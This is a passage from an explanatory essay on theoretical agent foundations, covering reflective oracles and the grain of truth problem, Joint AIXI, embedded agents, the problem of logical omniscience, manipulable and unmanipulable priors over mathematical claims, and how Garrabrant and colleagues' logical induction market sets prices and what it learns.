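Nachbar's theorem also requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart, which always picks a move that the randomised strategy might make. Wyeth and colleagues show that some strategies in their class have none. They number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle about program *t*'s next move and does the opposite. Program 50, for example, can't be the deterministic counterpart, because in round 50 it makes a move that the defined strategy would never make. This diagonal argument shows that the class fails the theorem's requirement, so the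 impossibility result doesn't apply to it.

Foster and Young objected that rational players randomise only when two moves are exactly equal in value, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. With a reflective oracle, a player's forecast depends partly on the outputs the oracle assigns to programs that never produce one, and the oracle can assign them so that the two moves are exactly equal in value.

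This reply works only for payoffs that a program can compute. Foster and Young draw the payoffs at random from a continuous range, where almost every number is uncomputable, and Wyeth and colleagues exclude such payoffs. The exclusion matters little in practice, since any real payoff is close to a computable one, but it shows how much the result depends on the oracle, which has to produce exact ties between real numbers.

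### Predicting one's own actions without an oracle

A simpler way to put AIXI inside its world would be to apply the Solomonoff prior to its whole history, including its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines this agent, called Joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

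Wyeth and Hutter test Joint AIXI on a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the next observation copies it. If the actions are 0, 1, 1, the history is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever the actions are, because its hypotheses don't predict actions and the copying hypothesis never loses weight. In Joint AIXI, each hypothesis must predict the actions too, and gains or loses weight according to how well it does so. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action it has just taken. The probability it gives to the whole series of copies shrinks to zero.

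The failure is partly technical. The Solomonoff prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales them at each step so that they add up to one, the agent learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

The bad sequence of actions is also a worst case that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its own behaviour is not among them, and Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as an adversary's choice. They don't know whether the agent would choose such a sequence. With a reflective oracle, the agent's behaviour is one of its hypotheses, so the question doesn't arise. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective oracle approach "excellent (and perhaps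 underappreciated)".

### Agents that learn from their own choices

In the work that solved the grain of truth problem for several players, each agent still treats its own choice as separate from the world it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation by making each hypothesis an entire universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent's own choices then become evidence about everything else.

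How an agent evaluates its actions matters when the other player is similar to it. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents evaluate each action by what it causes. One player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so both defect. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents evaluate each action by what they expect to happen given that they take it. If such an agent believes with probability *c* that its copy will make the same choice, it expects 3*c* from cooperating and 5 − 4*c* from defecting, so it cooperates whenever *c* is above five sevenths.

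A Solomonoff prior encourages such beliefs. A universe with two copies of a thousand-line program is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated programs of that length, because the description needs to include the program's text only once. The universe with copies therefore has a higher prior probability.

These agents have their own grain of truth problem, because their hypotheses must include universes that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor determines whether, under a single forecast, the probability that bit *b* follows the history *x* is greater than *p*. The forecast is an average over programs that may query the same inductor. It excludes programs that produce no output, to which a reflective oracle would assign arbitrary probabilities.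 The tradeoff is that all agents must share one prior, and they can query the inductor only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

The agents learn to predict what actually happens, but the guarantee about their actions is weak. They approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally by its own beliefs and experience never contradicts those beliefs. The authors prove that, when the agents are also uncertain about rewards, any set of deterministic strategies is such an equilibrium under some beliefs. The matching pennies players who were afraid to change their patterns would qualify. The authors suggest adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to these agents, but leave that to future work.

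### What the oracle takes for granted

All these agents have unlimited computing power. They weigh every program and learn immediately from the oracle what each one would do, however long it would take to run. They are therefore logically omniscient about the consequences of their hypotheses. The oracle adds uncertainty only about questions where a definite answer would be contradictory or where a program never produces an output. It doesn't help an agent that has a correct theory of the world but too little time to work out its implications.

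Fallenstein and colleagues chose this idealisation deliberately. If an agent with unlimited computing power still has difficulties, they must come from being part of its world. Reflective oracles solve at least the problem of self-reference in that setting. But an agent with such an oracle isn't smaller than its world in any sense that matters for computation.

The players must also share one oracle. Suppose two drivers have different reflective oracles. One oracle has everyone keep left, and the other has everyone keep right. Both oracles are consistent, but the drivers collide. In a longer game they might learn from their mistakes, but the proofs no longer guarantee it, because a program with one oracle may be unable to imitate a program with another.

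Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and admit it is hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that models itself, since the agent can use the same oracle for itself and its surroundings. The surroundings don't have to contain an oracle as long as some program with the oracle can reproduce their behaviour.

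### Is the grain of truth problem solved?

Wyeth and colleagues call their result a "formal and general solution" to the full problem. Kosoy and Pathak, writing in October 2026, cite that work and its two predecessors but say that finding a "general and natural" class "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles". They don't explain in their introduction what the oracles leave unsolved.

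Wyeth and colleagues have the better case on the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy, and also the best responses of players who think their opponents might be using any strategy in the class. Play in repeated games converges as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The original problem does not require that a real computer be able to run the players.

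Whether the class is natural is more doubtful, because its contents depend on the choice of reflective oracle. Every reflective oracle gives a class that includes all computable strategies, but the other strategies in it can vary widely. Since an oracle may assign any behaviour to a program that never produces an output, even an uncomputable strategy belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues ask how central or unique reflective oracles are among the possible solutions, and whether the classes share anything beyond the computable strategies.

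Kosoy and Pathak also want learners that run in a reasonable time, which the original problem did not require. They point out that realizability usually requires an agent to be more powerful than its environment. This isn't logically necessary, since agents with a reflective oracle can learn about agents as powerful as themselves. But the proof gives every agent unlimited use of the same oracle, and nobody has found a comparably broad class of environments for agents with limited computation.

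## Why can ordinary probability not handle unproved mathematical facts?

Suppose someone asks a reasoner without an oracle whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The reasoner knows how to calculate π, so the answer follows from what it already knows, but it hasn't done the calculation. The laws of probability don't allow it to assign a probability of about 10 percent, even though that seems sensible.

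Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give a short argument for this in *Logical Induction*. If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, so a reasoner must give B at least as much probability as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. The reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, then by the same argument the reasoner must be certain that it is not. The reasoner can therefore assign only a probability of 1 or 0, and it can't tell which is right without calculating the digit.

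Bayes' law is suited to uncertainty that thinking cannot resolve, such as not knowing how a coin landed out of sight. Uncertainty about the digit is different because thinking alone would resolve it.

### Dutch books

We could let the reasoner break the laws of probability, but the standard defence of those laws is that a reasoner who breaks them can be made to lose money. Suppose a reasoner who gives a claim a probability of 10 percent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws, only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that is certain to lose it money.

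If the reasoner gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 12 percent, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each digit for 12 cents, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out $1, so the reasoner loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. At 10 cents each, the ten tickets would cost $1, and the bookmaker would make no profit.

But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can still win by buying the ticket for the right digit at 10 cents and collecting a dollar. This is also a Dutch book, because the digit is the same in every possible world and the reasoner therefore loses 90 cents in all of them. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner with limited computation always has calculations left to do, and someone else may have done them already, so only a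 logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every such bet.

### No program has coherent beliefs about arithmetic

More computing time would settle the digit of π, but no amount would let a program assign coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. The usual formal theory of arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, a list of axioms about the whole numbers from which one can prove the output of any program that finishes. Coherent probabilities must give 1 to every sentence the axioms prove and 0 to every sentence they refute.

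Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities. It could then sort sentences by answering "yes" to those with a probability above one half and "no" to the rest. It would always finish, and it would answer "yes" to everything provable and "no" to everything refutable. The diagonal argument rules out such a sorter too. Let *D* be a program that runs the sorter on the sentence "*D* outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The sorter is wrong in both cases, because the axioms refute the sentence after a "yes" and prove it after a "no".

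This is closely related to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, if a program can list the axioms of a consistent and sufficiently rich system, some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that one must choose between probabilities that no program can calculate and probabilities that are inconsistent with the theory. Only the second option is realistic for an agent smaller than its world.

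### Scales and trees

Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a scale with possible worlds as weights. An observation removes some of the weights and shifts the balance. They compare logic to a tree that grows forever from a seed of axioms, with consequences as its branches. An agent can't weigh a hypothesis against observations if it hasn't yet worked out what the hypothesis predicts, so the problem affects ordinary science as well as mathematics.

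Einstein's theory of gravity is an example. In 1915 he found that it explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century, and this raised his confidence in the theory. Bayes' law can't account for the increase. Let *h* be the theory and *e* the drift. Since *e* was already known, *P*(*e*) and *P*(*e*|*h*) are both 1, and

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}=P(h)$$

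The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, now called the problem of old evidence. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traces it to logical omniscience. Einstein learned that his equations implied the already known drift in Mercury's orbit, but an omniscient reasoner would have known that as soon as it considered the equations. Garber adds that it is absurd to call a person irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million when we would call them merely uninformed for not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

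### Why updating on proofs fails

One compromise is to start with computable probabilities that obey only simple logical rules, and treat each new proof as an observation. The reasoner would begin with inconsistent beliefs and correct them as it found proofs.

Suppose an agent gives two seemingly unrelated mathematical claims, A and B, a probability of one half each. There are four cases, each with a probability of one quarter: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Someone then proves that A implies B. This rules out the case where only A is true. A holds in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability drops to one third.

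Next, someone proves that C implies A, where C is a new claim with a probability of one half. This rules out the cases where C is true and A is false, which made up half of the probability that A is false. The odds against A fall from 2:1 to even, so the probability of A returns to one half.

In general, a proof that A implies B changes the odds on A like this:

$$\frac{P(A\mid A\to B)}{P(\neg A\mid A\to B)}=P(B\mid A)\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

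If *P*(*B*|*A*) is one half, each such proof halves the odds of A. Ten of them in a row, each with a new B, lower the probability of A from 50 percent to less than 0.1 percent, and ten proofs of the other kind raise it back to 50 percent.

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can do this to any reasoner of this type without proving anything false. The sorting argument guarantees the steady supply of suitable claims that the manipulator needs. If the reasoner gave every theorem a probability above one half given *A*, its probabilities would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. So there is always some theorem *B* for which *P*(*B*|*A*) is at most one half. Since *B* is a theorem, "*A* implies *B*" is one too, whatever *A* is. Refutable claims serve as *C* in the same way.

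The manipulation depends on telling the reasoner that A implies B without telling it that B is true. In the example, this lowered the probability of A to one third. If the reasoner then learned that B is true, the probability of A would return to one half, because B is equally likely whether or not A is true.

Each step can be reasonable on its own. The Banach–Tarski theorem says that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that a mathematician who learns this can reasonably become less confident of the axiom. The problem is ignoring how the proofs were selected. Someone who sees a friend take only red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the friend is picking at random or picking out the red ones.

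Demski worries mainly that reasoners will cause these swings themselves, even without an adversary choosing which theorems they see, because they choose which proofs to look for and may unknowingly choose a misleading order. The swings also affect claims that someone later proves or refutes, so a reasoner can be almost certain of a false claim until someone refutes it. Updating on the fact that a sentence is provable, instead of on the sentence itself, does not prevent the swings.

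Demski and Garrabrant connect this failure to realizability. Every hypothesis such a reasoner has contradicts some theorem, so none is right. Its beliefs can swing for much the same reason as those of the agent with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin.

### A prior that resists manipulation

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that nobody can drive up and down in this way. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the construction:

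1. Give every sentence *S* some positive weight μ(*S*), with all the weights adding up to one.
2. Draw sentences one after another with these weights, skipping any that contradict the earlier ones by simple Boolean logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not").
3. Treat the resulting sequence as the order in which the world announces truths. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence.
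4. When someone proves a sentence, update on the fact that this sentence came next, not just on the fact that it is true.

As long as the earlier sentences leave A open, A might be the very next one drawn, and so might its negation. The probability of A therefore stays within fixed limits, whatever proofs arrive:

$$\mu(A)\;\le\;P(A)\;\le\;1-\mu(\neg A)$$

Further implications have less and less effect, as a small example shows. Suppose the reasoner has just seen a proof that A implies B, and the only sentences left to draw are A, not-A, B and not-B, with equal weights. Drawing A makes A true, drawing not-A or not-B makes it false, and drawing B leaves it with an even chance of being true. The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 37.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent under the simpler rule. If B and not-B each had only a hundredth of A's weight, the probability would be 49.8 percent.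 Since all the weights add up to one, a manipulator soon runs out of claims with enough weight to change the probability much.

Beliefs under this prior also converge regardless of the order in which proofs arrive, and the limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced. If these include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent with the theory. This doesn't conflict with the sorting argument, because the reasoner's beliefs are incoherent at every stage before the limit.

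The prior has significant drawbacks. At most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1 percent or more, so the limits allow the probability of every other sentence to swing across almost the whole range, though not forever. Readers pointed this out in the comments on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). The reasoner also never learns that someone is selecting the proofs, so after a thousand one-sided theorems it still expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw with the original weights. It expects the world to settle every sentence eventually, but a list of theorems will never settle them all. It recognises only Boolean contradictions, so it can give some probability to combinations of claims that a longer proof would rule out. Demski still regarded logical induction as the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty.

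### Earlier attempts to relax omniscience

Philosophers knew about the problem long before MIRI worked on it. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967, Leonard Savage asked how a rational person should bet on a distant digit of π, and Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the laws of probability so that they apply to a logical relation only once the reasoner knows about it. Under this rule, a reasoner who has not calculated the digit may give it 10 percent. But the rule doesn't explain why 10 percent is better than 90, or account for the reasons mathematicians usually have to think a conjecture likely or unlikely before anyone proves it.

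Garber tried to keep the laws and change what they apply to. A scientist working on one problem needs only a small language with a few hypotheses, some possible observations and sentences such as "*h* implies *e*". Garber treats each of these as a single unit with no inner structure. As far as the small language is concerned, "*h* implies *e*" could be true or false, like "it is raining", so a coherent reasoner may give it any probability. He adds one condition to make the sentence behave like an implication:

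$$P(B\mid A\text{ and “}A\text{ implies }B\text{”})=1$$

Garber proved that a reasoner can satisfy this condition and remain uncertain about every implication of this kind, except in the trivial case where Boolean logic alone makes A true and B false. Einstein can then start out unsure whether his equations imply Mercury's drift, discover that they do, and update by Bayes' law in the usual way.

This explains how learning an implication could change a belief, but it barely constrains the implication's initial probability. The reasoner must still recognise every Boolean truth in its small language. The time needed to check these by any known method can grow exponentially with the number of basic sentences, so even this part of omniscience can be too much for a limited agent.

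In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities on the sentences of a rich logical language to be coherent, and Garrabrant and colleagues build on his definition. He also proposed a condition for general claims, which says that the probability of "every number has property F" is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that the first *n* numbers all have it. A reasoner that checked more and more cases without finding an exception would then approach certainty that the claim is true. This condition is extremely demanding, although it sounds modest.

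### The limits of computable inductive logic

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how demanding it is. The paper starts from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a formal theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough for science, so it should at least include arithmetic, and the theory's probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

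Mercier and colleagues first consider a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every true sentence of arithmetic has a probability of 1. No program can calculate such probabilities, because no formula of arithmetic can even define them. A formula that did would also define which sentences are true, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Gaifman and Snir knew this, and asked only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the mathematics for which they wanted a rich language.

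They also show that Gaifman's condition causes the trouble even if the reasoner is required to be certain only of theorems. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, Peano arithmetic can prove it for any single even number, so the reasoner must give a probability of 1 to each case, and to the first *n* cases together for every *n*. By Gaifman's condition, it must then be certain of the whole conjecture from the start, even if no proof exists. Repeating this step for more complicated sentences forces certainty about every truth of arithmetic.

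Without the condition, coherent beliefs can be limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues go through all the sentences in order and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences accepted so far, in which case they accept its negation. Giving accepted sentences a probability of 1 and the rest 0 produces coherent beliefs. Averaging the probabilities from several such lists, each starting from different empirical assumptions, gives values between 0 and 1. A program can compute these beliefs in the limit by assuming that there is no contradiction until it finds one and then revising its list.

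Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities over arithmetic are limit-computable at best. No program can calculate them, and none can approach them steadily from below or from above, which would at least justify a statement such as "the probability is no less than 30 percent". Limit-computable beliefs come with no such guarantee, so Mercier and colleagues consider them useless in practice.

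The theorem covers probabilities that assign 1 to everything Peano arithmetic proves and that add up correctly for sentences that it proves incompatible. It doesn't cover a reasoner that violates these requirements at first and gradually comes closer to meeting them. Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define computable probabilities that learn logic in this way. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B, which is close to Garber's condition.

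Such a reasoner needs a standard for its beliefs in the meantime, and Dutch books can supply a weaker one. A bettor can sell the reasoner ten tickets at 12 cents each without knowing anything about π, but needs a long calculation to work out which ticket to buy. Hacking and Eells had both called for a standard that would allow a reasoner to lose some bets. Garrabrant and colleagues made this precise by requiring, roughly, that no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

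## What does logical induction solve?

Garrabrant and colleagues precisely defined a logical inductor, a reasoner that no quick betting strategy can exploit, and found a program that meets the definition.

### A market in sentences

"Logical Induction" treats every sentence of a formal language as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent.

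A deductive process, such as an automatic theorem prover, slowly releases theorems. By day *n*, for instance, it might have released everything that Peano arithmetic proves in at most *n* characters. The reasoner sees these theorems and tries to assign probabilities to other sentences well before their proofs arrive. It has to write these probabilities down, which separates what it already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count before saying whether a sum of several dozen ones is even.

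A trader is a program that places orders in this market. On day *n* it may run for a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Its order can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but must vary continuously with them. For example, a trader can buy a whole share at 49 cents or less and a shrinking fraction of a share as the price rises from 49 to 50 cents, but it cannot buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and none at 50 cents or above.

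### What it means to exploit the market

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, which the reasoner doesn't know yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every world that the released theorems still allow. A world here is any way to label every sentence "true" or "false", as long as those theorems are labelled true and the labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Some of these worlds contain contradictions that only a longer proof would reveal, and the valuation includes them until that proof arrives.

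Let *D<sub>n</sub>* be the theorems released by day *n*, *T<sub>i</sub>* the trade on day *i*, and *W*(·) the value of cash and shares together in world *W*. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\big\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ consistent with }D_n\,\big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, but its possible gains exceed every sum. The logical induction criterion says that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

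A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, spending five dollars. The deductive process then releases the theorem "A or B", though the axioms settle neither A nor B. At least one of A and B is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars.

The criterion still allows a trader with the right digit of π stored in its program to win a bet on that digit at 10 cents. But the price cannot stay at 10 cents forever, because the trader could then buy another share without risk every day after the proof appeared.

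### A trader that profits from slow learning

Suppose a program *f* takes an extremely long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each *n*, let sentence *n* be "*f*(*n*) is 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are easy to write down, and running *f* on input *n* proves sentence *n*. Suppose that proof appears on day 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a trader checks the price of sentence *n* on day *n*. If the price is below 90 cents and the trader holds no share in an unproved sentence, it buys one share and keeps it until the sentence is proved. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and each purchase eventually earns at least 10 cents. If the price of the day's sentence were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would always find another share to buy, and its gains would have no limit.

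In a logical inductor, then, the price of sentence *n* on day *n* can be below 90 cents only finitely many times. The same argument works for 99 cents and for 99.9 cents, so

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\to 1$$

where φ<sub>*n*</sub> is sentence *n* and ℙ<sub>*n*</sub> gives the prices on day *n*. The prices must therefore rise long before the proofs appear. On day 40, the proof of sentence 40 is still more than a trillion days away.

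Without the limit on unproved shares, the trader would not count as exploiting the market, even though it would win every bet. If it bought a share every day at just under 90 cents, it would own 991 unproved shares by day 1,000 and could lose almost 900 dollars in some world that the proofs so far allow. Its possible losses would grow without bound.

The example also shows how long the criterion could allow prices to stay too low. If they did, the cautious trader would start on day 1 and buy sentences 1, 2, 4 and 16 in turn, collecting on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. It might have made only 40 cents by then, and its next payment would come on day 2<sup>65,536</sup>. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could profit faster, but the criterion sets no deadline.

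### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines all the traders into one and then finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing:

1. **List the traders.** The list consists of every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that runs over its limit, or produces no valid order, makes no trade that day. Only the first *n* traders on the list take part on day *n*.
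2. **Cap their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number *b*, the algorithm makes a version that can lose at most *b* dollars. It shrinks any order that could break this limit in some world the theorems still allow.
3. **Combine them.** A single "trading firm" places all their orders at once, but multiplies those of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>.
4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day *n* gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars in any world.

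The firm's total gain is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. Its weights also limit its total losses from the budgeted traders to two dollars. Suppose trader 3 could exploit the market without ever being more than four dollars down. The firm would receive 1/128 of this trader's unlimited gains and lose at most two dollars on all the others, so its gains would be unlimited. This contradicts the one-dollar limit, so trader 3 cannot exploit the market, and the same argument applies to every other trader on the list.

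The last step needs a fixed point. Take any set of prices and see what the firm would order at those prices. Then raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lower it by the number it wants to sell, without going below 0 or above 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\varphi)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\varphi)+T(\varphi))\big)$$

Here *T*(φ) is the firm's order for φ at the prices *p*, with sales counted as negative. If the rule leaves the prices unchanged, the firm either makes no net trade in a sentence, buys it at a full dollar or sells it for nothing. It can't gain in any of these cases. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous rule that turns a list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list leaves some list unchanged. The rule is continuous because the traders' orders change continuously with the prices. The algorithm tries one list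 of fractions after another until it finds one close enough to the fixed point.

Suppose one trader orders 0.8 − *x* shares of a sentence at price *x*, another orders 0.4 − *x*, and the first has twice the weight of the second. Their orders cancel when 2(0.8 − *x*) + (0.4 − *x*) = 0, which gives a price of two thirds. The first trader buys exactly what the second sells. Whichever is wrong loses money, and if it keeps losing, its budget eventually stops it from affecting the price.

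A Bayesian also weighs many experts, but each of a Bayesian's hypotheses has to predict every observation, while a trader can use just one pattern. For example, if A costs 50 cents and "not A" costs 30, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar without knowing what A means. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that allowing such narrow traders is one of the main reasons their approach works. No trader has to contain a true account of all of arithmetic, so the method doesn't have to assume realizability in this domain.

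### What logical inductors learn

Many results follow from the criterion, and most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market in which the result failed.

**Each sentence's price converges to a limit.** If the price instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. These limits are coherent but only limit-computable, which is the best that Mercier and colleagues' result allows for coherent beliefs about arithmetic.

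If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for under 50 cents, another for under 25, another for under 12.5, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. After a hundred purchases, its shares would be worth 100 dollars in any world where the sentence is true, and the theorems never rule out all such worlds.

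Logical induction departs from Gaifman's condition on general claims, as its treatment of consistency shows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor learns to expect no contradiction among proofs of up to *f*(*n*) characters by day *n*, for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. But the probability it assigns to there being no contradiction at any length remains below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues had to give up Gaifman's condition because no computable method can both satisfy it and become coherent in the limit.

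**Logical inductors learn patterns before proofs.** The result about the slow program *f* holds for every family of theorems that a polynomial-time program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before checking it. Logical inductors also learn relationships between sentences. Even when an inductor cannot predict whether *f*(*n*) is 0, 1 or 2, its prices for the three possibilities soon add up to about one dollar, because a trader could otherwise profit by buying or selling all three together.

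**Unpredictable digits get sensible odds.** Let sentence *n* be the claim that the 10<sup>*n*</sup>th digit of π is a 7. If no trader can find a pattern in these digits in time, the price of sentence *n* on day *n* approaches 10 cents. If the price were 15 cents, a trader could sell shares, pay out a dollar on about one in ten, and make 5 cents per share on average. Logical induction therefore gives a reason to prefer 10 percent to 90, which Hacking's more permissive rules did not.

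**Probabilities match frequencies.** Suppose infinitely many sentences in an easily listed family cost between 75 and 85 cents, each on its assigned day. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to a value between 75 and 85 percent. The Bayesian who thought that a fair coin must favour one side by two to one would fail this test, because a trader could buy heads whenever the price was near 33 cents and win half the time.

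The proportion of true sentences may never settle down, even when the prices are reasonable. Suppose one distant digit of π determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. A price of 50 cents is reasonable throughout. But if the group of a million sentences turns out to be true, at least 90 percent of all the sentences up to that point are true. When the proportion doesn't settle down, the theorem guarantees only that it returns to the right range again and again. The guarantee is stronger for sentences spaced far enough apart that a trader can learn whether one is true before the next comes up.

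**The market also prices sentences about its own prices.** It can do this because a formal language that can describe programs can describe the program that sets the prices. A logical inductor learns to give a probability near 1 to sentences such as "the price of φ<sub>*n*</sub> on day *n* is between 60 and 70 cents" when they are true, and near 0 when they are false. The guarantee excludes prices very close to either end of the range, but the excluded margin shrinks over time.

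The probability a logical inductor gives a sentence now approaches the probability it expects to give that sentence later. It also treats its later probabilities as reliable. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give φ a probability above 95 percent, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95 percent now, even if φ seems unlikely without that assumption.

This last result bears on Demski and Garrabrant's worry that an agent without Bayesian updating would work against its own later actions. A logical inductor changes its prices as it spends more time computing, and these changes don't follow Bayes' law. But if its prices kept moving in a direction that a trader could predict, the trader could profit, for example by buying before a rise and selling after it. In the long run, the inductor therefore avoids the predictable reversals that an efficient bookmaker could exploit.

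### A sentence about its own price

Self-reference seems to threaten all this. Gödel's methods make it possible to write, for each day *n*, a sentence χ<sub>*n*</sub> that is true exactly if its own price on that day is below 80 cents:

$$\chi_n\ \leftrightarrow\ \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<0.8$$

If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true and the share is worth a dollar, but at 90 cents the sentence is false and the share is worthless, so no price can indicate a definite answer and be correct.

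Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ<sub>*n*</sub> on day *n* tends to 80 cents, and that with any other threshold *p* between 0 and 1, the price tends to *p*. If the price were below 70 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on all those days, so a trader could buy shares, wait for the deductive process to confirm the price, and gain at least 30 cents per share. If the price were above 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling shares that turned out worthless. The same argument shows that the price can't differ from 80 cents by any fixed amount, however small, on infinitely many days.

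The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on. Traders would profit by buying if noticeably more than 80 percent of the sentences were true, and by selling if noticeably fewer were, so the proportion keeps returning to about 80 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking what probability you give to the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80 percent at ten o'clock tomorrow." If you become confident that the claim is true, you should become less confident in it, and vice versa.

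The continuity rule makes this possible. A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at 80 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must make no trade at some price in between. Reflective oracles deal with the same kind of contradiction by answering at random, but logical induction uses no randomness here. Each χ<sub>*n*</sub> is definitely true or false, and anyone who can calculate the price of day *n* exactly can find out which.

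No trader can calculate the day's prices. If a polynomial-time program could, a trader could use it to see which side of 80 cents the price was on, and would win on every χ<sub>*n*</sub>. A logical inductor must therefore need more than polynomial time to compute its prices, and it resists paradoxes because those prices are harder to compute than any trader that bets against it.

With a threshold of 50 cents, these sentences form a contrary sequence of the kind that defeats every computable predictor. By the diagonal argument, the predictor must lose at least one bit on every sentence, and a logical inductor's loss approaches that minimum.

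The paradox also limits the inductor's trust in its later self. Given that tomorrow's price of such a sentence will be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should disagree with that price. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of about 50 percent. The theorem about self-trust therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

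### What the guarantees leave out

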